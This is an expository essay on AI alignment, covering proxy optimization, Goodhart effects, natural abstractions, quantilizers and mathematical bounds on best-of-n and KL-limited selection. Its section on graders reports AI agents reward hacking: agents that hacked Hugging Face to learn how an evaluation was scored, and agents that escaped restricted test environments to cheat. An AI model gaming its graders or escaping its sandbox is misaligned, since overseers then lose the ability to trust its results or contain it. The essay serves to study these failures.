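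Arbital credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with observing that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push the features left out of the goal to extreme values. This can happen even when the goal leaves out very little. In an invented example, people are only as happy as the lower of two numbers, their satisfaction with life and their positive emotion. An AI system has instead learned to measure happiness as 51% of the satisfaction plus 49% of the emotion. The two formulas agree whenever the numbers are equal, as they are in every ordinary life in this example. An optimizer then gets 100 points to divide between satisfaction and emotion.

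| Satisfaction | Positive emotion | Learned score | Actual happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 0 | 51 | 0 |

The optimizer chooses the second row, which gains one point on the learned score and loses all the happiness. More data about ordinary lives wouldn't have prevented this, because every ordinary life fits both formulas exactly. Even a few lives with high satisfaction and little positive emotion would have helped, so the variety of the training data matters more than the amount.

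Fixing the goal by hand is harder than it looks. In Arbital's example, an AI system has to fill a cauldron, which takes four buckets of water, and it floods the workplace because more water scores higher. If its owners forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms, it builds other machines to move the water. If they give full marks for four buckets and no extra marks for more, it may still keep pouring, to raise the chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. If they accept any plan that is 99.9% likely to succeed, flooding the workplace still qualifies, and the system might choose it because some internal step selects plans that use less disk space. Early tests may not reveal such problems. A system whose goal is to produce smiles may look fine while it is weak, because it can then only get smiles by making people happy.

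These examples are weak evidence about a learned concept that is already close to the human one, because they are thought experiments and smiles were a crude stand-in for happiness. Alexander (2018), in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, considers concepts that are much closer together. He starts from a statistical point about correlated traits that Lewis (2014) made in *Why the tails come apart*. People with strong arms usually have strong grips, but the person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip.

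Suppose both traits follow a normal distribution, with a correlation of 0.9. People whose arm strength is 4 standard deviations above average have a grip that is, on average, 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 standard deviations above average. Among a million people, about 159 have a grip at least that strong, but only about 32 have arm strength at least 4 standard deviations above average. So at least 127 of the 159 people with strong grips are not among the 32 with the strongest arms.

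This kind of divergence is mild, since the person with the strongest arm will still have an excellent grip. Alexander thinks something similar is true of happiness. Scandinavian countries rank highest when people rate their lives from worst to best possible, Latin American countries when they report positive emotions, and African countries when they say how meaningful their lives are. A child learns the word "happiness" from clear cases, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain, which don't determine how much life satisfaction, positive emotion and meaning each count. Two people could agree on 99.9% of questions about who is happier and not notice that their concepts differ slightly.

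Moral theories diverge much more. Utilitarians and religious believers agree that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad. In Alexander's caricature, the utilitarian ideal is a universe tiled with rats on heroin, while the religious ideal is people singing hymns forever in giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Neither side would consider the other's ideal even second best. The theories are like train lines that share a track through the city center and then run far apart.

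This is a problem for the case from convergence, because people have similar brains and grow up with much the same moral examples. It is also a problem for anyone who wants an AI system to match "the human concept" of goodness, since people may not agree on extreme cases. Alexander exempts ethical naturalists, who think there are moral facts and can aim at whatever is actually ethical. A reader of the essay proposed a cautious rule that scales several moral theories to agree on ordinary situations, then judges each option by its lowest score under any of them. The rule would exclude any option that is terrible under even one theory, but it would not protect against an error that all the theories share.

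The diamond is an easier case because anyone who could look inside the vault would agree on whether the diamond was there. Christiano and colleagues deliberately keep to questions with such clear answers. The human concept gives an answer to these questions, and the difficulty is getting the AI system to report it.

### Natural and merely convergent concepts

Premise 2 would be doubtful if the structure of the world determined which concepts a learner acquired. In *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (May 2026), Kulveit, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, accepts that learners converge but thinks that this alone is not evidence that the world determines their concepts. Learners may have the same concept because they faced similar pressures in similar surroundings.

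The comparison is with convergent evolution. Sharks, dolphins and ichthyosaurs (extinct marine reptiles) had very different ancestors but came to look alike because they all needed to swim fast. But the shape also depends on having a spine, which evolved only once. Squid and octopuses, which have no spine, hunt in the same seas and look very different from sharks.

Kulveit thinks some concepts depend on very little, because computation uses energy and every learner therefore benefits from compact descriptions. An apple described atom by atom has about 10²⁵ degrees of freedom, but a few variables, such as position and momentum, are often enough. Aliens would probably discover arithmetic and think in terms of approximate objects. If they were about our size and lived in similar surroundings, they might also have concepts of containers and tools. They would be more likely to share our concepts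 of money and promises if they had studied Earth or learned from human data.

Image classifiers are the main example of networks with fragile concepts. They recognize apples in ordinary photographs as people do, but a barely visible change to the picture can make a network classify it as a toaster with high confidence. Kulveit contrasts these networks with a classifier that processes each image at several resolutions and seems to have more human-like concepts. He concludes that whether a network has human-like concepts depends on its design as well as its data.

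One reader replied that the convergent evolution of wings and the physical laws of flight are two sides of the same phenomenon, since wings would not converge without those laws. This seems right, and it means we can't sort concepts into those that come from the world and those that come from shared pressures. But the laws of flight only shape the bodies of things that fly. The distinction is therefore a matter of degree. It depends on how many other conditions must hold before learners arrive at the same concept, and whether changes in design, training or optimization would remove any of them.

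Another reply to Kulveit's post defended natural abstractions by arguing that convergence requires only two conditions that nearly every learner shares, the need to predict well and the need to save time and memory. The commenter conceded that the hypothesis would be too weak to be interesting if convergence required much more.

Neuroscientists have a related dispute about what the remaining differences between networks mean. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes the "Anna Karenina scenario", named after the opening of Tolstoy's novel, in which all successful models are alike but each unsuccessful model fails in its own way. If that is correct, the differences are mostly errors, and better models should differ less.

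*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that many differences are useful adaptations. An organism's Umwelt is the part of the world that it can sense and act on and that matters to it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet light but not red. A network's Umwelt depends on its design, training data and objective. Networks and brains should therefore have similar representations where their constraints overlap, and different ones elsewhere.

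They point to systematic differences. Mantis shrimp have sixteen types of photoreceptor and people have three. People from different cultures can be subject to different visual illusions, and most standard vision networks rely more on texture and less on shape than people do. Bosch and colleagues suspect that a bee would not develop human representations even with a bigger brain and more data. If the same is true of AI systems, making them larger won't necessarily remove the differences that an optimizer could exploit.

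Bosch and colleagues explain the observed convergence by pointing out that researchers have mostly compared networks that share a human-centered Umwelt, or perceived world. People took the photographs, named the categories and based parts of the networks' designs on the brain. Networks trained on very different data and objectives would be a better test. Bosch and colleagues do allow for some universal representations, such as that of a solid obstacle, which vision, touch and echolocation can all detect.

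The hypothesis is a reinterpretation of existing results and isn't directly about optimization. It is also partly good news, because a model that learns from human text and pictures shares much of our Umwelt and so should have fairly human concepts. There is less reason to expect this of a system that learns mainly by trial and error on tasks people don't perform, such as operating the vault's machinery.

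### Whether goodness is a natural concept

A natural concept of goodness would matter more than a natural concept of a diamond. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post about Wentworth's work, describes the hope of "alignment by default", in which a system acquires a usable concept of human values just by learning about the world. *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform* reports that the AI safety researcher known as Davidad, whose earlier safety plan involved a formal model of the entire world, now believes that current models are grasping a natural abstraction of the Good and would become better still if they improved themselves. This amounts to denying premise 2 for goodness.

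Kulveit discusses Claude Opus 3, a language model from the AI company Anthropic whose behavior has persuaded some people of the same thing. If its concept of goodness is natural, handing decisions over to such systems looks more promising, and further training could do harm by pulling a good system toward its developers' narrower goals. If the concept is merely convergent, Opus 3 may be genuinely good in ordinary use, but its concept could fail once a strong optimizer relies on it, so more reinforcement learning would be a reason for concern. Kulveit doesn't know which is true.

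In *Dialogue*, a debate on whether there is a natural abstraction of good, one participant thinks that the models' grasp of goodness makes alignment much easier than expected. The other says that neither people nor language models have discovered such an abstraction, and that human morals already fail badly outside ordinary experience.

Evolution gives some support to the doubters. A reader of Kulveit's post pointed out that human moral instincts seem to be adaptations to life as an intelligent social primate, so different human cultures might share a concept of goodness that intelligent colony insects would not. Another reader answered that instincts determine what we want, while concepts determine how we classify things. A language model could therefore learn the human concept without having human instincts, and training it to predict what people write strongly encourages this.

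The defender of natural abstractions who replied to Kulveit guessed that goodness is not natural for agents in general, but said it might be for an agent whose task is to predict people. Even then, a model trained on human writing could learn either what is good or what people would call good given what they can see. These are hard to tell apart in most human writing, just as the two reporters are hard to tell apart when everyone can see what happened to the diamond.

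## The view that learned concepts need not withstand strong optimization

Some researchers accept that an AI system's concept of a diamond, or of goodness, will differ from the human one in extreme cases, but don't think this has to matter. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that a system with the right motivation would have no reason to look for those cases. Christiano and colleagues suggest that people may only need answers to clear-cut questions. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed an agent that limits the damage from errors by searching less hard.

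Turner and Taylor reject premise 3 of the worst-case reply for the systems they want people to build, because those systems would not simply return whatever scores highest. Christiano and colleagues instead reduce the number of concepts the argument threatens.

### Agents that act from their values

Turner objects to designs in which an actor proposes plans, a grader scores them, and the actor cares only about the score. The vault's planner works this way. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, Turner argues that an agent that cares only about how many diamonds a very smart person expects from a plan doesn't care about diamonds, because an error in that person's judgment serves it as well as a real diamond. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat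 smarter than the actor.

To illustrate the alternative, Turner imagines two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares about working hard, while the other cares about how highly his mental model of his mother would rate his plans. At first they behave the same way. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, which slightly raises her rating of any plan that involves the gym, so the second child starts spending time there. As he gets cleverer, he finds larger errors in the ratings, until he discovers that drawing strange scribbles on a blackboard would raise the rating from 9 to 10,000,000. The first child has no reason to draw them, because he cares about working hard and not about the rating.

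Turner treats a value as an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. Someone who values candy may have thousands of small dispositions, such as reaching for candy when it is in view or planning a trip to the shop when hungry, and would still value candy after losing a few of them. Two people can have slightly different concepts of candy and both end up with plenty of it. A score that a powerful search will maximize has to be accurate for every plan the search might find, but a value only has to lead to sensible decisions in the situations the agent encounters.

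Such an agent still has to plan. In Turner's rough sketch of a diamond-making agent, it starts with no plan, generates five possible changes, and adopts one that it predicts will lead to more diamonds. It repeats this until it can't find an improvement. The agent's values also influence what it decides to think about next. Suppose it could simulate a manipulative superintelligence that would convince it that the simulation itself produces diamonds. If the agent foresees this, it will also foresee that it won't get any diamonds, so it will think about something else.

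Turner accepts that these agents can fool themselves. A child who values hard work might read some popular neuroscience and ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him less distractible. This would be a terrible mistake, but he wasn't searching for plans that would fool him. Some bias toward overrated plans is unavoidable, but the damage depends on how many options the agent considers and where they came from. For example, a researcher who compares three projects while in a bad mood may choose the second best, which does little harm.

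Critics replied that this moves the problem to training. A mother who tries to teach her child to value hard work may instead teach him to value difficult challenges, and he may then enroll in harder and harder courses while his grades fall. Similarly, developers who reward an AI system for making diamonds may accidentally reward it for a picture of one. Or they may reinforce a liking for pretty, transparent rocks, and the system may later fill the universe with quartz. The system would then be getting what it values rather than exploiting its own evaluation, and only its developers would call the result an edge case.

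Turner thinks some discrepancies matter much less than others. If one person is fanatical about pink diamonds and another about white ones, superintelligent versions of both would make diamonds, but a system that wants high evaluations would not. This argument is persuasive when the two concepts differ only in color, or when the agent lacks a few dispositions, but less so if the system's concept of a diamond also includes perfect imitations. An agent with that concept could sincerely want diamonds and still accept an imitation, because it would count the imitation as a diamond. Turner's proposal therefore relies on training to produce roughly the human concept, which the argument from convergence is supposed to show.

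An agent can optimize against its own concept without wanting to deceive itself. One critic imagines a diamond-making AI that finds a way to improve efficiency by 0.001% by allowing some impurities. Across an enormous number of factories this is a large gain, so the AI has to work out how impure a diamond can be. If it keeps looking for savings, it will move toward the cheapest material that still fits its concept of a diamond. A planner can avoid thoughts that it recognizes as traps, but this doesn't protect it when its concept is wrong and the plan looks like good engineering.

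The critics also questioned whether considering only a few plans makes an agent safer, since whatever generates those plans may already have selected them for the wrong property. Turner's argument is strongest against a planner that evaluates every possible plan. It is weaker when applied to an agent that becomes much more capable and considers many more unusual ideas, although Turner expects such an agent to take care to preserve its values as it changes.

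### Whether today's systems study their graders

Turner does not object to using graders in training, because rewards can shape how a system makes decisions without becoming its goal. A model rewarded for collecting diamonds might come to care about diamonds, but it might also come to care about whatever produces the reward. There is some evidence that current systems pay attention to what produces their rewards. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, seemed mainly to be trying to learn how an evaluation was scored.

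There have been other such cases. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic has reported agents escaping from their restricted test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR, which evaluates AI models, has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to investigate what motives led to the most serious incidents and how training and deployment produced them.

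An agent might study its grader because it wants a high score for its own sake, or because it treats the scoring rule as the best available description of the task, much as a conscientious student reads a marking scheme. In either case, it can use what it learns to find the grader's errors. It would be hard to rely on agents having no interest in their graders without first finding out why these agents studied theirs. The incidents are weaker evidence about whether learned concepts fail under pressure, because a scoring program is not a learned concept.

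### Questions with clear answers

Christiano and colleagues keep both the search and the grader but require less of the grader's concepts. They aim for what they call narrow elicitation, in which a reporter needs to answer only questions that already make sense to a person and have an unambiguous answer for anyone who understands what is happening. It doesn't have to explain unfamiliar ideas or settle borderline cases.

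They think there is a good chance that this would be enough to use powerful AI safely. If AI systems can keep people safe and give them time to become wiser, people can leave difficult questions about what they want to their later selves. In a future that is going well, it should be obvious that people are alive and healthy. If that is open to interpretation, something has already gone wrong, so a planner could avoid such futures without deciding how to classify them. This would remove much of the difficulty that Alexander raises about extreme cases of happiness or goodness, since utilitarians and religious believers can agree on whether someone has eaten even if they disagree about the best possible universe.

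Many of the useful questions are about causes. Suppose a camera shows a person leading a normal life. The usual explanation is that this is really happening, but the figure could also be an actor, an automaton, or someone whose neurons are controlled by tiny computers. These alternatives look normal only because someone deliberately made them look that way. In those cases, the reporter doesn't have to explain how they work, as long as it doesn't give the usual explanation.

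A question about an object's causes can have a clear answer even when its classification is unclear. If an AI system assembled a strawberry atom by atom, people might disagree about whether it is really a strawberry, but they could agree that it didn't grow on a strawberry plant. Someone who wants a strawberry that grew on a plant can also ask where that plant came from, and trace its origins back to plants that existed before the AI did anything unusual.

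Christiano and colleagues also outline how narrow answers could guide decisions with distant consequences. A person compares possible versions of themselves in 24 hours' time and picks the one they would most trust to decide what happens next. They might reject a version who has missed a meal. The chosen version then picks a later version in the same way, and the AI predicts each choice. This continues until a much later and presumably wiser version judges the original action. Small errors could accumulate, but people already run this risk whenever they make choices that affect who they will become.

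The AI would mostly need to keep people safe and acquire resources for them to use later, and it wouldn't need to predict that final person's opinions in any detail. The proposal assumes that these aims are compatible, and that people are content for AI systems to do only the basics while humanity decides what it wants.

Manipulation is harder to deal with. Suppose a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain more paperclips picks a ten-second advertisement to show you. Five years later, you decide to devote your life to making paperclips. You are alive and well fed, nobody has replaced you with an automaton, and you can't find anything wrong with the reasoning behind your decision. A narrow reporter could answer every question correctly and still not warn you, because it isn't meant to distinguish chance influences from a plan that works for reasons you don't understand. An optimizer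 can therefore produce an outcome you would have hated even though every narrow question still has a clear answer.

As a remedy, Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing the versions of you who might have seen different advertisements. Because you had no strong preference between the advertisements beforehand, and almost all of those versions would dislike a future devoted to paperclips, the AI should give little weight to a version who likes it, even if nobody can explain what the advertisement did.

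However, an unusual outcome can also occur without manipulation. If most possible mixtures of gases would slowly drive people mad, averaging over atmospheres would favor the judgment of people who had gone mad over that of people who breathe normal air. Christiano and colleagues would therefore give extra weight to conditions like those humans are adapted to. They acknowledge that formalizing this would be complicated and may require an AI to answer counterfactual questions that a reporter can't.

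Even the reporter's answers to unambiguous questions have to withstand a search, since a planner will favor futures in which the reporter wrongly answers that the diamond is safe. For this reason, Turner would also reject an agent that aims to get a good answer from the reporter. With narrow elicitation, people need fewer robust concepts, but the remaining ones, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, have to be very robust.

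Christiano and colleagues agree that people could avoid the danger by not building AI systems that choose incomprehensible plans based on their predicted results. But they worry that such systems may be very effective, in which case someone will probably build them despite the risks.

### Quantilizers

If strong search is the problem, one response is to search less hard. A system that accepts any good enough plan could still choose a bad one, as with the flooded workplace, or it could build a maximizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the quantilizer, Taylor's more precise proposal. It starts from a base distribution, such as the plans a person would be likely to think of. It ranks these plans by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of them at random, favoring those that are more likely under the base distribution. A quantilizer will rarely build a maximizer if people would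 rarely think of doing so.

Suppose a security guard at the vault is equally likely to propose any of 1,000 plans, one of which tampers with the camera and produces the best-rated video.

| Share of plans kept (q) | Plans left | Chance of tampering | KL divergence from the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitating the guard) | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0 nats |
| 10% | 100 | 1% | 2.3 nats |
| 1% | 10 | 10% | 4.6 nats |
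| 0.1% (choosing the best score) | 1 | 100% | 6.9 nats |

A quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as the guard to choose any given plan. Taylor uses this to prove that its expected harm is at most 1/q times the guard's. If tampering loses a $10 million diamond, the guard's expected loss is $10,000, and a quantilizer that keeps the top 10% of plans has an expected loss of $100,000. The limit also applies to harms nobody has thought of. It doesn't require the learned concept to agree with the human one at all, because the protection comes from the guard's habits. The concept only has to rank plans well enough that the top 10% are better than average.

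Taylor also shows that no other rule achieves a higher expected score with the same guarantee. Any rule that makes some plan more than 1/q times as likely would break the guarantee if all the harm came from that plan. Within this limit, a rule maximizes the expected score by making the highest-scoring plans 1/q times as likely and dropping the others, which is what a quantilizer does.

A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* compares this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model on a learned score and penalize its KL divergence from the original model. The penalty also discourages unusual outputs, but it doesn't set a fixed limit on how much more likely any one output can become. The policy that best balances score and penalty multiplies each output's original probability by e^(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and then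 rescales the results to add up to 1.

If the 999 honest plans all have the same score and β = 1, the chance of tampering is 13% when the tampering plan scores 5 points more and 96% when it scores 10 points more. A quantilizer uses only the order of the scores, so a large error does no more damage than a small one that puts the same plan at the top. With a KL penalty, the safe amount of optimization depends on how large the errors can be, which several theorems address.

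### What a limited search gives up

MIRI notes that a quantilizer depends heavily on its base distribution. Suppose the vault faces a new kind of burglar. Only one plan in 10,000 would stop the burglar, while one in 1,000 would tamper with the camera. If both kinds of plan get the top rating, the quantilizer is ten times as likely to tamper with the camera as to stop the burglar, whatever share of plans it keeps. Limiting the search helps only if good solutions are more common than convincing fakes among the plans the quantilizer draws from.

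The base distribution may also contain too many fakes. In a discussion of *When to use quantilization*, readers considered schools that judge teachers by their students' test scores. A school could choose at random from the teachers with high scores, which works reasonably well if few of them have raised their scores by teaching to the test. If all the teachers do this as much as they can, the guarantee is worthless. Drawing plans from an AI model that has already learned to study its scorer would have the same weakness.

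Repeated decisions also weaken a quantilizer's limit on risk. A quantilizer that keeps the top 10% can make a harmful action ten times as likely, so over six separate decisions it can make a harmful sequence a million times as likely. Taylor imagines an AI system that buys or sells one share every minute while another computer records each purchase as 0 and each sale as 1, and later runs the record as a program. Each trade would be ordinary, but together they could form the code of a dangerous AI. Choosing the whole sequence as a single plan restores the tenfold limit, but leaves the agent much less room to improve each decision.

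The guarantee also assumes that the effects missing from the score can only be harmful, and that the guard's plans do little harm on average. According to *When to use quantilization*, if those effects could be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation has a guaranteed minimum. Ordinary actions might have large distant effects that roughly cancel out, and selecting among those actions could keep the bad effects while losing the good ones. If possible losses are limited but gains are not, choosing the plan with the best score can have a better guarantee than imitation.

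*When to use quantilization* therefore suggests that quantilizers will suit tasks where doing somewhat better than a person is enough, and where the score and the human examples together capture everything important. It leaves open whether any very important task meets these conditions. The owner of the vault wanted an AI because people couldn't work out how to operate the machinery, so a base distribution of human plans may contain very few that work.

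## How much optimization average agreement can bear

If few of the guard's own plans work, the vault's owner will want to search harder than a quantilizer allows. How hard the owner can safely search depends partly on ε, the probability that the learned concept and the human one disagree about an ordinary plan. When people say that two concepts agree, they usually mean that ε is small, and there is a simple mathematical limit on how much a search can magnify it.

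### How quickly selection finds disagreements

Best-of-n can return a plan on which the concepts disagree only if at least one of its n draws is such a plan. Each draw has probability ε of being one, so best-of-n returns one with probability at most nε. The same bound follows from the density of ranks, n·uⁿ⁻¹, which never exceeds n, so best-of-n can't make any set of plans more than n times as likely as it was. This is a change-of-measure argument, which bounds a probability under a second distribution by multiplying the probability under the first by the largest ratio of the second's density to the first's.

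In the worst case, the disagreements score higher than everything else. A single such draw is then enough to win, and the chance of returning one is exactly

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001, the chance of at least one disagreement is 1.6% for n = 16, 63% for n = 1,000 (as in the tampering example), and nearly 100% for n = 10,000. So if two concepts agree on 99.9% of ordinary plans, their agreement can survive best-of-16 selection fairly well but may not survive best-of-10,000.

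The risk also depends on where the disagreements fall in the ranking. If they are spread evenly, the chance of choosing one stays at 0.1% however many plans the search draws. If they fill the band between percentiles a and b, the chance is bⁿ − aⁿ, where n is the number of plans drawn. For a band just below the 99th percentile, this peaks at about 3.5% when n is near 100 and is negligible by n = 1,000, because the search almost always finds a plan that scores above the band. Disagreements at the very top of the ranking, however, become more likely to be chosen as n grows.

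The limit also implies a lot of testing. To keep the chance below 1% at n = 1,000 in the worst case, ε has to be about one in 100,000 or less. To establish that with 95% confidence, the owner would need to check about 300,000 randomly chosen plans without finding a disagreement. Someone would also have to know the right verdict on each plan, and people can't follow most of the vault's plans.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, apply the same step to comparisons. Their ε is the chance that the learned and true rewards disagree about which of two ordinary answers is better. If best-of-n selects one of the two answers, that chance rises to at most nε. They also prove that, in the worst case, no method based on sampling and scoring answers can win much more often than a well-tuned best-of-n.

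They offer a variant that stops the growth. It works like a quantilizer that keeps the top 1/M of the answers, so disagreements become at most about M times as likely, no matter how many answers it draws.

### The same limit for other methods

Reinforcement learning has no n, but developers can measure its KL divergence K from the original model. If P is the chance that the optimized model returns a disagreement, then

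P log(P/ε) + (1 − P) log((1 − P)/(1 − ε)) ≤ K.

The left side is the KL divergence after sorting all outputs into two groups, "agree" and "disagree". Sorting discards detail, which can never increase a KL divergence (the data-processing inequality). *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) uses the same inequality to show that the standard formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n is an upper limit even when several outputs can share a score.

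The table compares the two limits for ε = 0.001. The last column covers any method whose KL divergence equals the value the formula gives for best-of-n.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Highest chance of a disagreement with best-of-n | Highest chance with any method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.4% | 15% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.6% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | over 99.9% | 100% |

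A KL budget protects much less than a small n because a method can use the whole budget to make one rare set of outputs more likely. Real training may use most of its budget on other changes, but developers can't tell from the KL divergence alone whether it has.

### What a correlation guarantees

Researchers often report a correlation or an average error instead of ε. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with only three possible outputs.

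| Output | Ordinary probability | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy has a correlation of 0.88 with quality on ordinary outputs, but it gives the worst output the highest score. Best-of-n would therefore select the worst output whenever it was among the n samples.

| n | Chance of the bad output | Average quality |
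|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.76 |
| 64 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 256 | 99% | 0.40 |

A little selection helps because it mostly replaces mediocre outputs with good ones. Once those gains run out, further selection only picks the bad output more often.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking as optimizing a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy and ending up with a lower true reward than that policy's. In the paper's traffic simulator, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes when cars drive normally, but optimizing for speed breaks the correlation and makes commutes longer.

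Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a correlation can still guarantee some improvement if the optimized policy stays close enough to the base policy. To see why, measure both rewards in standard deviations and split the proxy into two parts, r times the true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. The optimizer can exploit the remainder only by moving away from the base policy, which gives

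true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)] / r.

Here r is the correlation and χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of (new probability / old probability − 1)² over the base policy's outputs. Mroueh shows that χ² is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) for best-of-n, or roughly n/2.

If the proxy scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.9 guarantees an improvement for up to just over 50 draws, and a correlation of 0.99 for up to just over 1,000. With more draws than that, the true reward may well keep rising, but the correlation no longer guarantees it.

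A low average squared error also allows large errors on the answers that optimization selects. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that the loss from a reward model's errors can grow with the square root of n, the number of answers sampled, and constructs cases in which it does. On a scale from 0 to 1, a root-mean-square error of 0.01 on ordinary answers allows an average error of about 0.22 on the answers that best-of-1,000 selects.

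### Why a similarity score is not enough

The similarity scores in the case from convergence don't provide ε. Harvey and Lipshutz (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, show that CKA can be understood as an average, over many tasks, of how closely the best linear readouts (weighted sums of neurons) from two networks match. "The diamond is real" is only one readout, so the average can be high even if the two networks' readouts for it don't match at all.

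Suppose two networks represent the broad category of a scene identically, along one direction. Each uses a second direction to tell real diamonds from fakes. Activity along this second direction has a tenth of the standard deviation of activity along the first, and is statistically independent between the two networks. Linear CKA weights each direction by the square of its variance, so the score is still 0.9999. But if each network classifies diamonds by whether activity along its second direction is above or below the median, the two will disagree half the time.

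A low score can mislead too. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of similarity measures, describes an experiment in which researchers altered networks to produce CKA scores chosen in advance while barely changing the networks' behavior.

CKA is still informative about ordinary behavior. *Human alignment of neural network representations* found that pairs of vision models with higher CKA scores also made more similar odd-one-out choices. But this trend across many pairs of models and many questions doesn't limit the error rate of any particular concept. To estimate ε, researchers have to compare the verdicts directly, on inputs from the distribution the search will draw from. For the vault, those inputs are plans, so a test on photographs of diamonds would not provide the estimate.

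### When errors do no harm

A proxy can be wrong very often and still be worth optimizing, although the calculations so far have treated every disagreement as a potential disaster. Suppose the proxy score U is the true value V plus an error X, where V and X are independent standard normal variables. The proxy then puts a quarter of all pairs of outputs in the wrong order, so the bound nε reaches 100% after four draws.

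On average, though, half of any score is true value:

E[V | U] = U/2.

Best-of-16 raises the true value by 1.25 standard deviations on average, best-of-1,000 by 2.3, and best-of-10,000 by 2.7. The proxy score rises twice as much as the true value on average, but more selection never lowers the average true value. This proxy disagrees with the true ranking far more often than the one in the three-output example, yet it is much safer to optimize.

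The result depends on the error having a light tail, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, while the true value is still normally distributed. The probability that an output's true value exceeds 10 is then less than 10⁻²³, while the probability that its error does is one in a thousand. Almost every output that scores above 10 will therefore have a large error and an ordinary true value.

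Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the true value has no upper limit, and the error is independent of it and has a light enough tail, then selecting for higher and higher scores raises the true value without limit. They also prove that if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's, the average true value of the selected outputs eventually falls back to what it would be without optimization, which they call catastrophic Goodhart.

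A KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent this. If the scores themselves have the 1/x³ tail, a policy can behave normally except that once in every 100,000 tries it returns an output that scores above a million. This raises the average score by about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. With light-tailed scores, a tiny KL divergence allows only a tiny gain.

Kwa and colleagues then looked at the tails of the score distributions of two reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and a medium-sized one, Starling 7B-alpha. Scores were roughly normally distributed for the Pythia model on random text and for Starling on 16,000 passages written by a language model. Starling's scores on random text were harder to interpret. A search for high-scoring text also found little to exploit. A policy that 1% of the time returned the best text from the search would be 13 nats from the original model,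 but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03.

This is mildly reassuring about reward models of that time. Light-tailed scores suggest that the errors are light-tailed too, but they don't prove it, and the search covered very little of the space of possible texts.

Independence between error and value is the more doubtful condition. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that is right on average at every level of true value but makes errors only on outputs of middling value. Strong selection then returns almost only middling outputs, because no others can score above their true value, and true value stops improving. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some dependence of this kind explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall under optimization, even though the reward models Kwa's group tested had light tails.

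*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls Goodhart's law benign when optimizing the proxy remains useful, weak when it becomes useless, and strong when it does harm. In an example from *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), the least valuable outputs tend to have the largest errors, so maximizing the proxy minimizes the true value.

The vault is a clear case of harmful dependence, because the tampering that inflates the score also lets the thief take the diamond. An AI that misjudges the cost of a plan by a random amount would be much less dangerous. We therefore need to know what kinds of input two concepts disagree on, as well as how often they disagree, to tell whether their similarity survives strong optimization.

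### How much more data helps

More human judgments should make a proxy more accurate and allow more optimization. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* estimates how much more. It imagines a pool of possible responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution. A policy sees the results of comparisons between pairs of responses, then receives a prompt and has to choose a response that suits it. Compared with a policy that knows nothing about the rewards, its average gain is limited by

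gain ≤ σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the KL budget in nats, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of the pool that suits a given prompt. The tighter of the two limits, the KL budget or the amount of data, determines the maximum.

The data part comes from the limited number of responses compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons give the policy no information about other responses, so at best it can find the best of those 2pM, and the best of m normal draws improves only with the square root of log m. The budget part resembles a limit that Mroueh proves for any reward whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's.

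If p = σ = 1 and the KL budget is large enough not to matter, the ceiling is 4.17 standard deviations above average with 3,000 comparisons and 5.16 with 300,000. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the ceiling by about 24%.

The paper also shows that a suitable proxy can get within a constant factor of the ceiling, and recommends increasing the KL budget in proportion to log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the possible improvement unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. The formula gives a point after which further optimization can't help, but it doesn't show true reward falling.

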